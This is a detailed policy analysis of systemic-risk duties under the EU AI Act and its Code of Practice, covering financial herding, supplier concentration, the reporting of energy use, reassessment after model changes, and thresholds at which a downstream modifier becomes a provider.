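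The Bank of England told lawmakers in April that its scenario analysis and simulations would focus on herding, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). It is also working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, on a simulated market with AI portfolio managers. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) listed this project as ongoing in June.

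The Bank's formal stress tests do not yet fill the gap. Its 2027 operational resilience test will include frontier AI, but Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) describes that exercise as a test of cyber incidents and disrupted services. In October, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported that turmoil caused by AI was only one option for the Bank's next system-wide exercise. The current exercise does include a fall in the value of AI companies. Such a fall could do great damage, but it is a poor fit for a provider's risk assessment because it would come from investors' expectations and debts rather than from anything a model does.

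### When a widely used model fails or disappears

The Financial Stability Board (2025), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, examined banks' reliance on a few AI suppliers and identified vulnerabilities of criticality, concentration and substitutability, meaning that the damage depends on how important the work is, how many firms use the same supplier and how easily they can switch. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a workshop in which members attributed concentration to the nature of the AI business and saw few alternatives, particularly for models and computing power.

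Having a second supplier may not be enough to protect a company from an outage. Suppose one model handles 40% of all business use, and every other provider can serve 10% more than it does now. If the leading model goes offline, the others can take on another 6% of the market, only 15% of the interrupted work. A company's backup plan can therefore work in a drill but fail in a real outage, when other companies are switching suppliers too. People may not be able to fill in either if the company has stopped hiring juniors who know how to do the work.

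A withdrawal lasts longer than an outage, and the provider can choose who loses access. In June 2025, the coding company Windsurf announced that Anthropic had cut off nearly all its direct access to Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice. Windsurf's product depended on other companies' models, and many of its customers wanted Claude. Windsurf turned to other hosts of the same models and promoted Google's Gemini as a substitute. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic sold a competing coding tool. The episode harmed one company and its customers, so it was not systemic, but it shows how dependence gives a provider power over firms it also competes with.

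A faulty update can do more damage than an outage because nobody notices it at first. If a model processes 2 million invoices a day and an update adds an error to one in 200, 10,000 more invoices will be wrong each day. If the companies using the model take two weeks to discover the fault, they will have 140,000 invoices to correct. Staying on an older version protects a company only until the provider retires that version.

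Dependence also makes other risks harder to control. Withdrawing or recalling a dangerous model would cut off every business built on it. A provider that does not know whether hospitals or payment companies rely on its model cannot judge how quickly it can safely withdraw the model.

### Who should answer for these effects

One view is that employment and financial stability are the responsibility of governments and central banks. Governments can change taxes, benefits and training programmes, and central banks can supervise lenders, but a model provider can do none of this. The Financial Stability Board (2026) also addressed its 12 proposed practices for responsible AI use to financial institutions, particularly their boards and senior managers.

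A causal argument also supports this view. Suppose five equally good models each do a fifth of the work that AI has taken over from people. If one provider withdraws its model, its customers move to the other four and hardly any jobs return. Each provider can truthfully report that its model makes almost no difference, even though the five together have a large effect. The usual method, which compares the world with and without one model, would attribute the harm to none of them.

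Hacker and colleagues criticise the Act for tying systemic risk to single models, and treat failures involving several models as a separate level of systemic risk. The Code is somewhat broader than the Act's definition. Its list of risk sources, in the copy hosted by the Future of Life Institute, includes interactions with other AI models and the number of business users. Under its preamble, signatories should also extrapolate current adoption rates when they identify risks. A signatory therefore cannot leave out a harm merely because other companies' models contribute to it.

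The Act gives little support to the further argument that gradual economic change is not a "risk" at all. Its definition of risk does not mention speed, and the Code treats speed only as a contributing characteristic. The change may also not stay gradual. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Goldman's finding that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. Years of slow change could therefore end in a wave of layoffs when the economy is weakest.

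The requirement that a risk be specific to the most advanced models is a more serious obstacle. Copilot reduced junior hiring with models far weaker than today's, so if the requirement is read in terms of risk level, only the additional displacement from a newer model would count. The harm from an outage depends mainly on how many firms use the model, not on what it can do. Correlated error is more plausibly specific to the most advanced models, because models seem to share more of their errors as they improve. But it is also the harm for which holding any single provider responsible is hardest.

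### What providers publish and what they could add

Providers have usage records that no statistics office collects. Anthropic's Economic Index matches conversations with Claude to the tasks in a US database of occupations, and distinguishes handing a task over to Claude from using Claude to help with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used four releases of the index, from March 2025 to April 2026. The first covered only consumer use, and the later ones also covered businesses using Claude through its programming interface. The researchers found that employment of young workers fell mainly in occupations where people hand tasks over to AI, and that employment was flat or rising where AI mostly assists people.

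OpenAI and Microsoft have published similar usage statistics. These figures leave out people who use other products or none, and they do not show what happened to a user's pay or job, which is why Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to government records. The index also records which tasks people bring to Claude but not how many working hours they spend on them. Meng and Chen conclude that employment studies would be more informative if they came with figures on AI hours for each occupation.

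A provider could not calculate from its own logs how many jobs its model will eliminate. It could, however, include the following in an economic assessment:

- The estimated working hours for which people use the model, by occupation and country, with automated use through the programming interface counted separately.
- The dates on which business customers adopted the model or a major upgrade, for researchers to link to employment records in confidence. Raymond and Dillon point out that AI companies often sell upgrades through contracts with fixed review dates, so others could repeat their method for newer products.
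- The number of customers that use the model for critical work such as payments or hospital care, how long each could manage without it, and whether they have tested a replacement.
- The results of running the model on financial scenarios alongside its predecessor and its main competitors, including how often they make the same mistake and what happens when many copies trade with one another.

The last item would require competitors to cooperate or a regulator to run a common test. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* calls for such audits of whole groups of models, though its evidence comes only from simulated markets. Customer lists are commercially sensitive, but a signatory could report them to the AI Office under the Act's confidentiality rules and publish only totals. The AI Office could then combine several providers' figures and find, for example, that most large banks in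 one country depend on the same two models.

Reporting exposure would not make a provider responsible for unemployment or for a bank's trading decisions. The provider has more control over the risk from dependence on its own model, because it decides how much notice to give before a withdrawal, how long to keep an old version available and whether to try an update on a few customers first. If it judged this risk to be systemic, it could set a condition for accepting it, such as not retiring a model until every customer that uses it for critical work has tested a replacement.

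## Harm to the environment

Electricity use is easier to measure than unemployment or lost trust, because a provider that runs its own servers can meter most of what they use. It is less clear whether this use counts as a systemic risk under the AI Act, and therefore whether a provider has to do more than record it.

The rules for advanced models mention the environment in the technical documentation, in the Code's examples of risks to consider and in the definition of a serious incident. They set no limits on energy use, water use or emissions.

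### The energy figure in the documentation

The technical documentation listed in the AI Act's *Annex XI* includes the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model", for general-purpose models with or without systemic risk. A provider that does not know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources it used.

The transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a form on which signatories report the energy used for training, in megawatt-hours. For inference (running the finished model), they report only the number of operations needed for a benchmark task, such as generating 100,000 tokens. A footnote explains that the energy used in inference depends on more than the model.

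Suppose the benchmark task takes 5 × 10^17 operations. Chips that perform 10^12 operations per joule would use about 0.14 kilowatt-hours, and chips a tenth as efficient would use about 1.4, but the entry on the form would be the same in both cases. Authorities see the form only if the AI Office requests it, and companies that build products on the model do not receive the energy entries.

A signatory may also enter "N/A" for training energy if a computing or hardware supplier has withheld critical information. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained that this exemption violates the Act (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*). The Commission replied that it could only judge the code as a whole (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). The Ombudswoman,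 who investigates complaints against EU institutions, opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*). The complaint seems well founded, because the same form asks for the number of training operations, and a provider that knows this number can usually make the estimate that Annex XI allows.

Regulators still lack a common method for measuring AI's energy consumption. Euronews (2024) quoted a Commission official as saying that during the negotiations on the Act "it was hardly possible to measure" it. The Commission consulted developers on the question until 15 May 2026, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* adds that the work covers training and use and may lead to an energy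 and emissions label. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Energy and resource efficiency* that standards bodies have not yet delivered the energy standards the Commission requested. Until they do, providers' figures may not be comparable, even when reported honestly.

### Environmental harm as an incident

The Act's definition of a serious incident includes "serious harm to property or the environment", a phrase the European Commission (2025) repeats in its draft guidance on incident reporting. That guidance is for high-risk systems and, as the law firm Freshfields points out, does not address the separate duty on providers of systemic-risk models. For those providers, the Code sets a reporting deadline of 15 days after the signatory learns that its model was involved.

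If an AI agent at a chemical plant opened the wrong valve and poisoned a river, the provider of the underlying model would have to report it. But emissions from a data centre build up over years, with no single event to report, so the incident-reporting rule will rarely apply to a model's own energy use.

### Is energy use a systemic risk?

Hacker and colleagues argue that environmental harm is a risk "specific" to the most advanced models, because these consume a disproportionate amount of resources. Larger models typically need more computation and water, and "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, use still more. Smaller models also cause emissions, so the argument relies on reading "specific" as a higher level of risk rather than a unique type. The paper cites work by the European Environment Agency and the European Central Bank on the economic effects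 of climate change as evidence of an impact on the Union market. It adds that the damage is close to irreversible, since carbon stays in the atmosphere for centuries, and that a hotter planet increases the demand for cooling.

The main objection to covering environmental harm is that it does not come from the model's capabilities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) identifies the hazard as energy-intensive data centres and describes it as "not tied to AI model capabilities". Emissions depend on the power supply, which can change without affecting what the model can do. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) notes that a developer can reduce emissions by training on a cleaner grid, since training does not have to take place near users.

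Hacker and colleagues could answer that developers now improve capability by using more computation. A reasoning model does better on hard problems partly because it computes for longer, so higher performance comes with higher electricity use. But electricity is then a resource used to achieve the capability, whereas Article 3 concerns risks specific to the capability. If two models are equally capable and one uses a tenth of the electricity, capability cannot explain the difference in harm. The objection is stronger on the current wording, so a signatory has a reasonable case for concluding that its model's electricity use is not a systemic risk.

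Another objection is that energy law already deals with the problem. On 21 September 2026, the Commission proposed a common rating scheme for data centres. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reports that it would apply to individual sites with more than 500 kilowatts of computing capacity, and that the first labels are expected in 2027. ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) gives the second quarter of 2027 as the planned date for a legislative proposal on minimum performance standards.

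These measures cover buildings, which leaves gaps. A data centre can earn a good efficiency rating while its total consumption doubles. The rating does not show which model caused the increase, and the scheme does not cover a model that a provider trains and runs in Texas, even if millions of Europeans use it. The energy figure in the Act's documentation could partly fill these gaps if it covered actual use and more people could see it.

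Experts also disagree about how serious the harm is. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, one respondent called it "a top risk" because AI adds to an already severe problem that politicians are unlikely to tackle. Another expected only minor or moderate harm from companies with efficient infrastructure and good environmental governance.

### What the published figures count

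Google's *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) estimates that the median text prompt in the Gemini app uses 0.24 watt-hours of energy and 0.26 millilitres of water, and emits 0.03 grams of CO2 equivalent. The energy figure includes the AI chips, the rest of the server, idle machines kept in reserve, and cooling, but not training, the internet connection or the user's device. Counting only the active AI chips would have given 0.10 watt-hours.

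Mistral's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) reported 1.14 grams of CO2 equivalent and 45 millilitres of water for a 400-token answer from its Large 2 model. That is 38 times Google's emissions figure and about 170 times its water figure. The two results do not show which model is cleaner, because Mistral's life-cycle study covers more of the supply chain, and its figures are for a 400-token answer while Google's are for a median prompt.

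Google's emissions figure also reflects its purchases of clean electricity, and works out at 125 grams per kilowatt-hour. On a coal-heavy grid that emits 800 grams per kilowatt-hour, the same prompt would cause about 0.19 grams of emissions, more than six times Google's figure.

Longer tasks use far more energy. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) that a typical question to GPT-4o used about 0.3 watt-hours, while one with 100,000 tokens of input used about 40. AI agents often read that much when they work through a company's files or code. *Energy costs of communicating with AI* (Dauner and Socher, 2025) compared 14 open models on 1,000 questions and found that reasoning models caused up to 50 times the emissions of models that answered briefly. The 14 models were all much smaller than frontier models, and newer models and chips have since changed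 the figures.

Company and world totals include much more than AI models. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, report that Google's emissions in 2024 were 51% higher than in 2019, and that Microsoft's had risen 29% since 2020, largely because of new AI infrastructure. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used up to 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. ManagEnergy puts this at 415 terawatt-hours a year, with projections of 945 by 2030. These electricity figures include video streaming, company databases and all other data-centre work.

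### From one prompt to a year

Suppose a hypothetical chatbot answers a billion prompts a day at 0.24 watt-hours each:

0.24 Wh × 1 billion × 365 = 87.6 gigawatt-hours a year

That is about 0.02% of the world's data-centre electricity, enough to supply about 25,000 households that each use 3,500 kilowatt-hours a year. Based on Google's per-prompt figures, the chatbot would also cause about 11,000 tonnes of emissions and use 95,000 cubic metres of water.

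If a retrained version needs five times as much energy per prompt, the total rises to 438 gigawatt-hours a year, enough for 125,000 households. That is still only about 0.1% of data-centre electricity, so it is hard to call one model's use a systemic harm to the climate. The local effect could be more serious, because the new version would draw an average of 50 megawatts instead of 10, a large extra load if it all falls on one town's grid.

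The calculation uses the median energy per prompt, which is the figure Google published, but a yearly total requires the mean. If 5% of prompts became agent tasks that used 100 times as much energy, and the other 95% still used 0.24 watt-hours, the mean would rise to 1.43 watt-hours and the yearly total to 521 gigawatt-hours, almost six times the original. A provider that tracked only the median would miss this increase because the median would not change.

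Training adds to this total. At an assumed 5 × 10^11 operations per joule, a training run at the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations would use about 5.6 gigawatt-hours, a sixteenth of the chatbot's original yearly consumption, and a run ten times as large would use about 56 gigawatt-hours. The training electricity reported on the transparency form may therefore be the smaller part of a popular model's electricity use.

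*AI, Climate, and Transparency* recommends that providers report the cumulative energy consumption of their servers. This would avoid the problem with medians, because the total includes both long and short tasks. The paper also recommends making the figures public so that customers could compare providers.

### When a new version needs more computation

The transparency chapter requires signatories to update their documentation for new versions of a model, so a provider would at least have to correct the energy entries. It might not have to redo its risk assessment. The Code mentions an increase in inference compute as one possible reason to do so, but in the context of material changes to what a model can do, tends to do or has access to.

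If the signatory has concluded that environmental harm is not systemic, it has set no criterion for accepting that harm, so higher electricity use cannot breach one. A fivefold increase in computation might still trigger a new assessment by making the model better at hacking. The signatory would then have to identify the risks again, including those to the environment, unless its earlier work was still appropriate.

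A signatory that does treat the harm as systemic could set a limit of, say, 200 gigawatt-hours a year. The original chatbot would be well below the limit and the retrained version would be at more than twice the limit, so the change would clearly be material. A yearly limit is better than a limit on energy per prompt, because a better model may need fewer prompts. If the old version took three prompts to finish a task and the new one takes one prompt that uses five times the energy, energy use per task rises by only two-thirds. More efficient chips could cancel out that increase. Google reported that its energy use per median prompt fell 33-fold in a year.

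The limit should therefore apply to expected total use, and the provider should check it before release and again as the number of users grows.

### What people do with the model

Building and running a model affects the environment directly through the electricity, water and hardware it uses. Indirect effects come from what people do with the model. Schön and colleagues use the term "systemic environmental risks" mainly for these indirect effects, with case studies on oil and gas, agriculture, and waste management. If a model makes it cheaper to find oil, the extra oil could cause far more emissions than the servers.

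One indirect effect is rebound, in which greater efficiency leads to more use. If a new version cuts the energy per task to a fifth and people give it eight times as many tasks, total energy use rises by 60%. Indirect effects can also be beneficial, for example when a model helps an engineer design a more efficient heating system.

| Effect | What the provider needs to know | How well it can estimate the effect |
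|---|---|---|
| Electricity for training | Chip hours, power per chip, cooling | Closely, if it or its cloud supplier meters the servers |
| Electricity in use | Mean energy per task, number of tasks | Closely for its own services, but poorly for copies that others download |
| Emissions and cooling water | Where and when the servers run, and on what power | Within a range |
| Mining and chip manufacture | Suppliers' data, lifetime of the chips | Roughly |
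| Rebound | Use before and after a change in price or ability | Partly, from its own records |
| Customers' activities | What customers did with the answers and would otherwise have done | Only through scenarios and surveys |

Providers can already publish estimates for the first three rows. Salesforce, a business-software company, gives energy and carbon figures for pre-training, post-training and inference in the documentation of some of its models. It calculates them from the hardware type, how heavily and how long the chips run, and the data centre's region. Its examples are specialised models for business tasks, such as matching first names, but the same inputs exist for a frontier model.

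The effects at the bottom of the table are the hardest to estimate, but they fit the Act's definition of systemic risk better than electricity use does. A model that finds oil deposits its predecessors would have missed does harm through its capability, so that risk could be specific to frontier models. The evidence is still thin. Schön and colleagues based their case studies on six interviews, two for each industry, and present them as illustrations, not as proof of how common the harm is. They want life-cycle and systemic risk assessments to be a condition of releasing a model, with a test that weighs its social benefits against its environmental harm. A provider could start assessing indirect effects by asking its largest customers in oil, farming and waste management what they now do with the model that they could not do before.

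## When a changed model must be assessed again

A risk assessment describes a model as it was when the provider tested it. After release, providers keep training their models, connect them to new tools and sell them to new kinds of customers, so even a careful assessment can be out of date within months.

The AI Act sets no interval for repeating the assessment. In its guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission interprets the duty as continuous throughout a model's life. It says providers may combine ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions about the model. The Code turns this into a schedule of light tests, updates to the Model Report and reviews of the Framework. A provider that has not signed the Code must devise its own schedule and justify it to the Commission.

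### Light tests between full assessments

Measure 1.2 of the European Commission's text of the Code requires signatories to run "lighter-touch" evaluations at set points throughout a model's life, including during training. These can be simple automated tests and do not have to meet the Code's standards for full evaluations, such as the use of independent outside evaluators.

The signatory chooses the points at which it evaluates the model and justifies them in its Framework. It can define them by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or affordances. For example, a signatory might run a short hacking benchmark every month, each time training compute doubles, and before it gives the model a new tool.

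A light test can show that something has changed, but it cannot establish that a risk is acceptable. The signatory then has to widen or deepen the assessment, or carry out a full one, depending on the results and on what it learns from monitoring and incidents. The Code does not specify how much a score must rise to require each response.

### Grounds for updating the Model Report

Every Model Report contains a justification for accepting the model's risks. Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update the report, on the basis of a full assessment, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has become materially weaker. The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

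- A condition that the signatory itself listed has come true. Each Model Report must state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further post-training, new tools or more inference compute.
- The way people use the model, or the way companies build it into products, has changed materially or will do so.
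- A serious incident or a near miss has occurred with the model or a similar one. A near miss is a situation that could have become a serious incident but did not.
- Something outside the model has weakened the evidence. Researchers may have shown that a test does not reflect real conditions, for example, or developed much better tests.

A model can therefore need a new assessment even if its provider has not changed it. For example, if a model failed to complete a simulated cyberattack with a budget of 10 million tokens, but outside researchers later show that it succeeds with 100 million, the original result no longer supports the decision to release it.

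If a signatory deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, it must complete the full assessment and the updated report before offering the changed model on the market. In other cases, it should complete them within "a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the grounds for the update. The Code sets no number of days.

The stricter deadline does not cover every deliberate change. A bug fix or a friendlier tone rarely undermines the justification, so it usually needs no full assessment. A more capable version that only the provider's own staff use falls under the looser deadline, because it has not reached the market. The provider must still find the risks acceptable before going ahead with that use.

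In a full assessment, signatories need not repeat the parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate. If a new version can operate a web browser but has no new knowledge of biology, the earlier tests of its knowledge of pathogens may still be valid, while the cyberattack scenarios need new work. Signatories can also keep an earlier decision that a harm on the wider list is not systemic, if the reasons for it still hold. This avoids a great deal of duplicated testing, but the signatory decides which parts are still valid.

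### The six-month update

For any model that is among its most capable on the market, a signatory must give the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months, even if nothing has gone wrong. The update again requires a full assessment. The signatory can skip it in three cases:

- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the AI Office last received the report or an update to it.
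- The signatory will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model for every systemic risk the signatory has identified.

The exception to the six-month update requirement covers only models that "have not changed", whereas elsewhere in Measure 7.6 a change has to be material to count. A modest round of post-training may therefore be too small to require an update by itself, but enough to keep the six-month deadline in force. A company that adjusts its main chatbot model every few weeks will hardly ever be able to use the exception.

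The exception for an imminent successor saves the signatory from writing two reports within a month. The Code does not address a delayed launch, but the update would then presumably be required, since the reason for skipping it would be gone.

Once a provider has released better models, an older one is no longer among its most capable, and the six-month deadline for updates stops applying to it. The grounds for an update still apply, but the provider has no fixed date by which it must check for them.

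### "Similarly safe or safer" models

Appendix 2 of the Code reduces the requirements for a model that is no riskier than one the signatory can already vouch for. The signatory still has to identify the model's risks and report to the AI Office, but it does not need independent outside evaluators before release, does not have to give such evaluators free access afterwards, and does not have to publish a summary of the Model Report. The exemption from outside evaluation applies to each risk separately, so a model may be exempt for biological weapons risk but not for cyber offence.

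The comparison starts with a "safe reference model", which must meet three conditions. First, either it has completed a full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received its Model Report, or it was on the market before the Code was published on 10 July 2025. Second, the signatory must have enough insight into its design, abilities and safeguards, which the Code assumes for the signatory's own models. Third, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable.

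A new model then counts as similarly safe or safer with regard to a risk if all of the following are true:

- The signatory does not foresee a materially different scenario for how the harm could happen.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks of general ability and of abilities specific to the risk. The signatory may disregard small increases that do not materially raise the risk.
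- Nothing else is known about the new model, such as weaker safeguards, that could be expected to raise the risk materially.

For these comparisons, the Code treats each version as a separate model, so a signatory can compare a new version with the previous version of the same model. Suppose the reference version solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks and a cheaper new version solves 38%. The new version meets the condition on scores. But if it can operate a web browser and the reference version cannot, the signatory may have to consider a new kind of attack, and the lower score alone does not qualify the new version for the relief for cyber offence.

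The rule for older models is generous. A model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's full assessment. This matters less each year, because frontier models have since become far more capable and only a model about as weak as those of mid-2025 could pass the comparison.

A more lasting problem is that small increases can add up over a chain of comparisons. If each version served as the reference for the next and scored 2% higher, ten steps would raise the score by about 22%, although each step looked minor. The appendix does not expressly forbid such chains, but it seems to rule them out, because a reference model released after the Code must have completed the full assessment, and the appendix describes similarly safe models as having skipped or reduced parts of theirs. It is safer to keep comparing new versions with the last one that completed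 the full assessment.

If a reference model loses its status, for example because an incident shows that it is more dangerous than its provider thought, the signatory has six months to find another reference model or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. That is a long time if the newer model has the same flaw. But the Code's definition of a "similar model" includes reference models, so the incident can also be grounds for updating the newer model's report sooner.

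### The yearly review of the Framework

A Model Report covers one model (or a few closely linked ones), while the Framework sets out how a signatory handles systemic risk across all its models. Under Measure 1.3, the signatory must review the Framework at least every 12 months, counted from the release of the model, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the Framework is no longer adequate or is not being followed. Such grounds include a new way of developing models, serious incidents, and safeguards that have become much less effective.

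The signatory has to examine whether its methods suit how people use its models now and will probably use them over the next 12 months. It also has to record any cases in which it did not follow the Framework, explain why, and plan how to prevent a repeat. This review can expose faults that an update to a Model Report would miss. For example, a provider may have set a risk tier too high, and then correctly find that each of its models falls below it.

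If the signatory changes the Framework as a result of the review, it must give the AI Office access to the new version within five business days of confirming it. A version is confirmed once the company's internal approvals are complete. The Code does not expressly require the signatory to send the AI Office the review itself.

### One year in the life of an invented model

Suppose a signatory releases its most capable model on Monday 1 February 2027. The dates in this invented timeline ignore public holidays.

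| Date | Event | What the signatory must do |
|---|---|---|
| 18 January 2027 | Two weeks before release | Confirm the Framework by this date, and give the AI Office access within five business days, by 25 January |
| 1 February | Release | Complete the full assessment beforehand, and give the AI Office the Model Report by the time of release |
| 8 March | The model can now operate a web browser | Complete a new full assessment and an updated report beforehand; if it confirms the update on 5 March, give access by 12 March |
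| 10 May | A rival reports a near miss at a waterworks involving a similar model | Decide whether its own justification still holds; if it confirms an update on 11 June, give access by 18 June |
| 18 December | Six months since the last report | Give the AI Office another updated report, because post-training in the autumn changed the model |
| 1 February 2028 | Twelve months since release | Review the Framework, and give access to any new version within five business days of confirming it |

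The signatory must confirm the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that the model falls in the systemic-risk class, and this further deadline may come earlier.

Measure 7.7 allows the Model Report to arrive up to 15 business days late, in this case by 22 February, if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith. The signatory must then send an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for releasing the model and any information on how the model changes the wider risk landscape.

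The browser counts as a deliberate change because it gives the model a new affordance. If the provider follows the Code's suggestion of 20 business days for most evaluations, it has to start testing on 8 February, a week after the model's release. The Code requires it to finish the assessment before customers get the browser on 8 March, but doesn't require the AI Office's approval. The Office may not see the report until 12 March, or early April if the provider uses the 15-day allowance.

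The near miss in May involves another company's model, so the signatory has no incident of its own to report. The event matters to the signatory only if it undermines the reasoning in its Model Report. Suppose the report assumed that plant operators would notice an AI agent changing their settings, but an operator at the waterworks noticed only by chance. The signatory decides within a week that this assumption was too optimistic, then spends four weeks on new tests. If its model could not have carried out the same steps, it could reasonably leave the report unchanged.

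Without any updates, the next report would have been due by 1 August. The Code requires a report "at least every six months", but the exception for unchanged models counts from the last report or update, so the March and June updates each appear to restart the six-month period. If the provider were about to release a more capable model on 10 January 2028, it could skip the December update. Neither update changes the date of the Framework review, which is counted from the release.

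### How a change can escape review

Whether a changed model must be assessed again depends largely on the word "material", which the Code does not define and the signatory interprets first. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and document biological risks, and that outsiders have limited insight into how providers respond to new findings before and after release. It adds that evaluations have covered settings such as trusted access programmes less consistently. If a provider gives selected biologists access to capabilities that it withholds from everyone else, the risk may change materially even though the public version stays the same.

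*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, *Tech Policy Press*, 2026) argues that safety work involves choices as well as findings, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Providers do not have to disclose these as choices. This matters especially for updates, because a provider that considers a change immaterial does not update its report, and the AI Office may never learn that a decision was made. Signatories must keep track of key decisions in their risk assessments, and the Office can ask for those records, but it first has to know what to ask for.

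The best check on this discretion is the list of conditions in the Model Report, because the signatory writes the list before knowing which changes it will want to release. The list helps only if it is specific. The AI Office could verify a condition such as "the justification fails if the model completes the simulated attack in any of ten attempts", but "the justification fails if capabilities increase significantly" adds nothing to the general rule.

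Small changes can also add up. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task 10% of the time at release, and the provider's justification holds up to 20%. Each monthly version raises the rate by 1.5 percentage points, and the provider treats any increase under 2 points as immaterial. After seven versions the rate is 20.5%, yet no single change has triggered an update to the assessment. If the provider had compared each version with the last one it assessed in full, the second version's 3-point increase would have triggered an update.

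The Code's wording favours comparing a changed model with its last full assessment, because the question is whether the justification given then still holds. The six-month update is a further safeguard for the most capable models, since it remains due if their capabilities have changed at all. Other models lack this safeguard, even a cheap one that most customers use.

Growth in use creates the opposite problem, because the risk changes while the model stays the same. If a model goes from 5 million to 500 million weekly users without any change to its capabilities, propensities or affordances, the signatory can skip the six-month update. A provider might dispute even this, because the Code lists the number of users under the heading "model affordances and other systemic risk sources" without making clear whether it is an affordance or one of the other sources. The natural reading is that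 it is one of the other sources, because an affordance is something a setting lets the model do.

A material change in use is a ground for an update, so a hundredfold increase should be examined. But the signatory must first notice the growth and judge it material. For harms that rise with the number of users, such as wrong medical advice or dependence on a single supplier, a provider could avoid this problem by stating in the Model Report the number of users above which its justification no longer holds.

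### When a new version is still the same model

A provider must carry out a full assessment before it places any new model on the market, but not every new version counts as a new model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, whatever the original provider develops after the large pre-training run is still the same model. The Commission explains that developers now build models through so many overlapping steps, such as merging the parameters of several versions, that it is difficult to say where one model ends and the next begins.

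A version number therefore has no legal effect. If version 6 comes from the same pre-training run as version 5, the Code's triggers and the general duty of continuous assessment determine whether it needs a full assessment.

The amount of further training makes no difference either. If a provider uses 2 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and another 3 × 10^25 to improve the model's reasoning, the result is still one model under the guidelines. Orrick notes that the threshold at which a modification creates a new model applies only to downstream actors. Another company that used a quarter as much compute to change the pre-trained model, 0.75 × 10^25 operations, would exceed that threshold.

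This treatment stops a provider from dividing responsibility for one product among models that are separate in name only, and the duty to assess continues after every release. But a provider can transform a model without a new placing on the market, the only event that always requires a full assessment.

### When another company changes the model

The Act does not specify when a downstream modifier becomes a provider. The basic test in the Commission's guidelines is whether the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator of such a change, the Commission uses whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

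For example, suppose a provider trained a model with 6 × 10^25 operations on 15 trillion tokens. A modifier reaches the threshold at 2 × 10^25 operations, which for a model of this size means training on about 5 trillion additional tokens. A legal-software company that fine-tunes the model on 5 billion tokens of contracts uses about 2 × 10^22 operations, a thousandth of the threshold.

If the modifier does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the guidelines instead use a third of the Act's thresholds. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. In the example, that is a sixth of the normal figure. A company that used 5 × 10^24 operations to modify the model would become a provider if the original developer had kept its compute secret, but not if it had published the number.

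It can also be unclear who made the change, for instance when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's API. The Commission suggests that control over the model's parameters may be an important factor. The developer usually keeps that control, so it may remain responsible for the fine-tuned version.

Anyone who modifies a systemic-risk model enough to cross the threshold must meet all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission. The Commission's reason is that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large change would affect the risk. This implies that the original provider should anticipate the effects of smaller changes. The Code supports this reading, since it requires signatories to make their safeguards robust enough to withstand attempts to remove them by fine-tuning.

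The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion, which it describes as primarily forward-looking. There were no signs of a change of approach in April or July 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives dates in both months for guidelines on general-purpose AI, but the rules it describes match the 2025 text. In May 2026 the web page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still showed only the original publication.

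The main criticism is that a modifier can change a model's risks drastically with little compute. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) point out that fine-tuning could make a model highly proficient in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear knowledge, or make it forget such knowledge. Both changes could take the same amount of compute but have opposite effects on risk. They propose measuring how far a model's behaviour has changed, with compute and the amount of data as simpler substitutes once experiments have shown how well they predict that change. They do not propose a cut-off, which they consider a matter of policy and law.

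*The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a legal analysis that leaves aside the systemic-risk rules, reaches a similar conclusion about the general rules. It identifies fine-tuning along the value chain as a possible way to avoid regulation.

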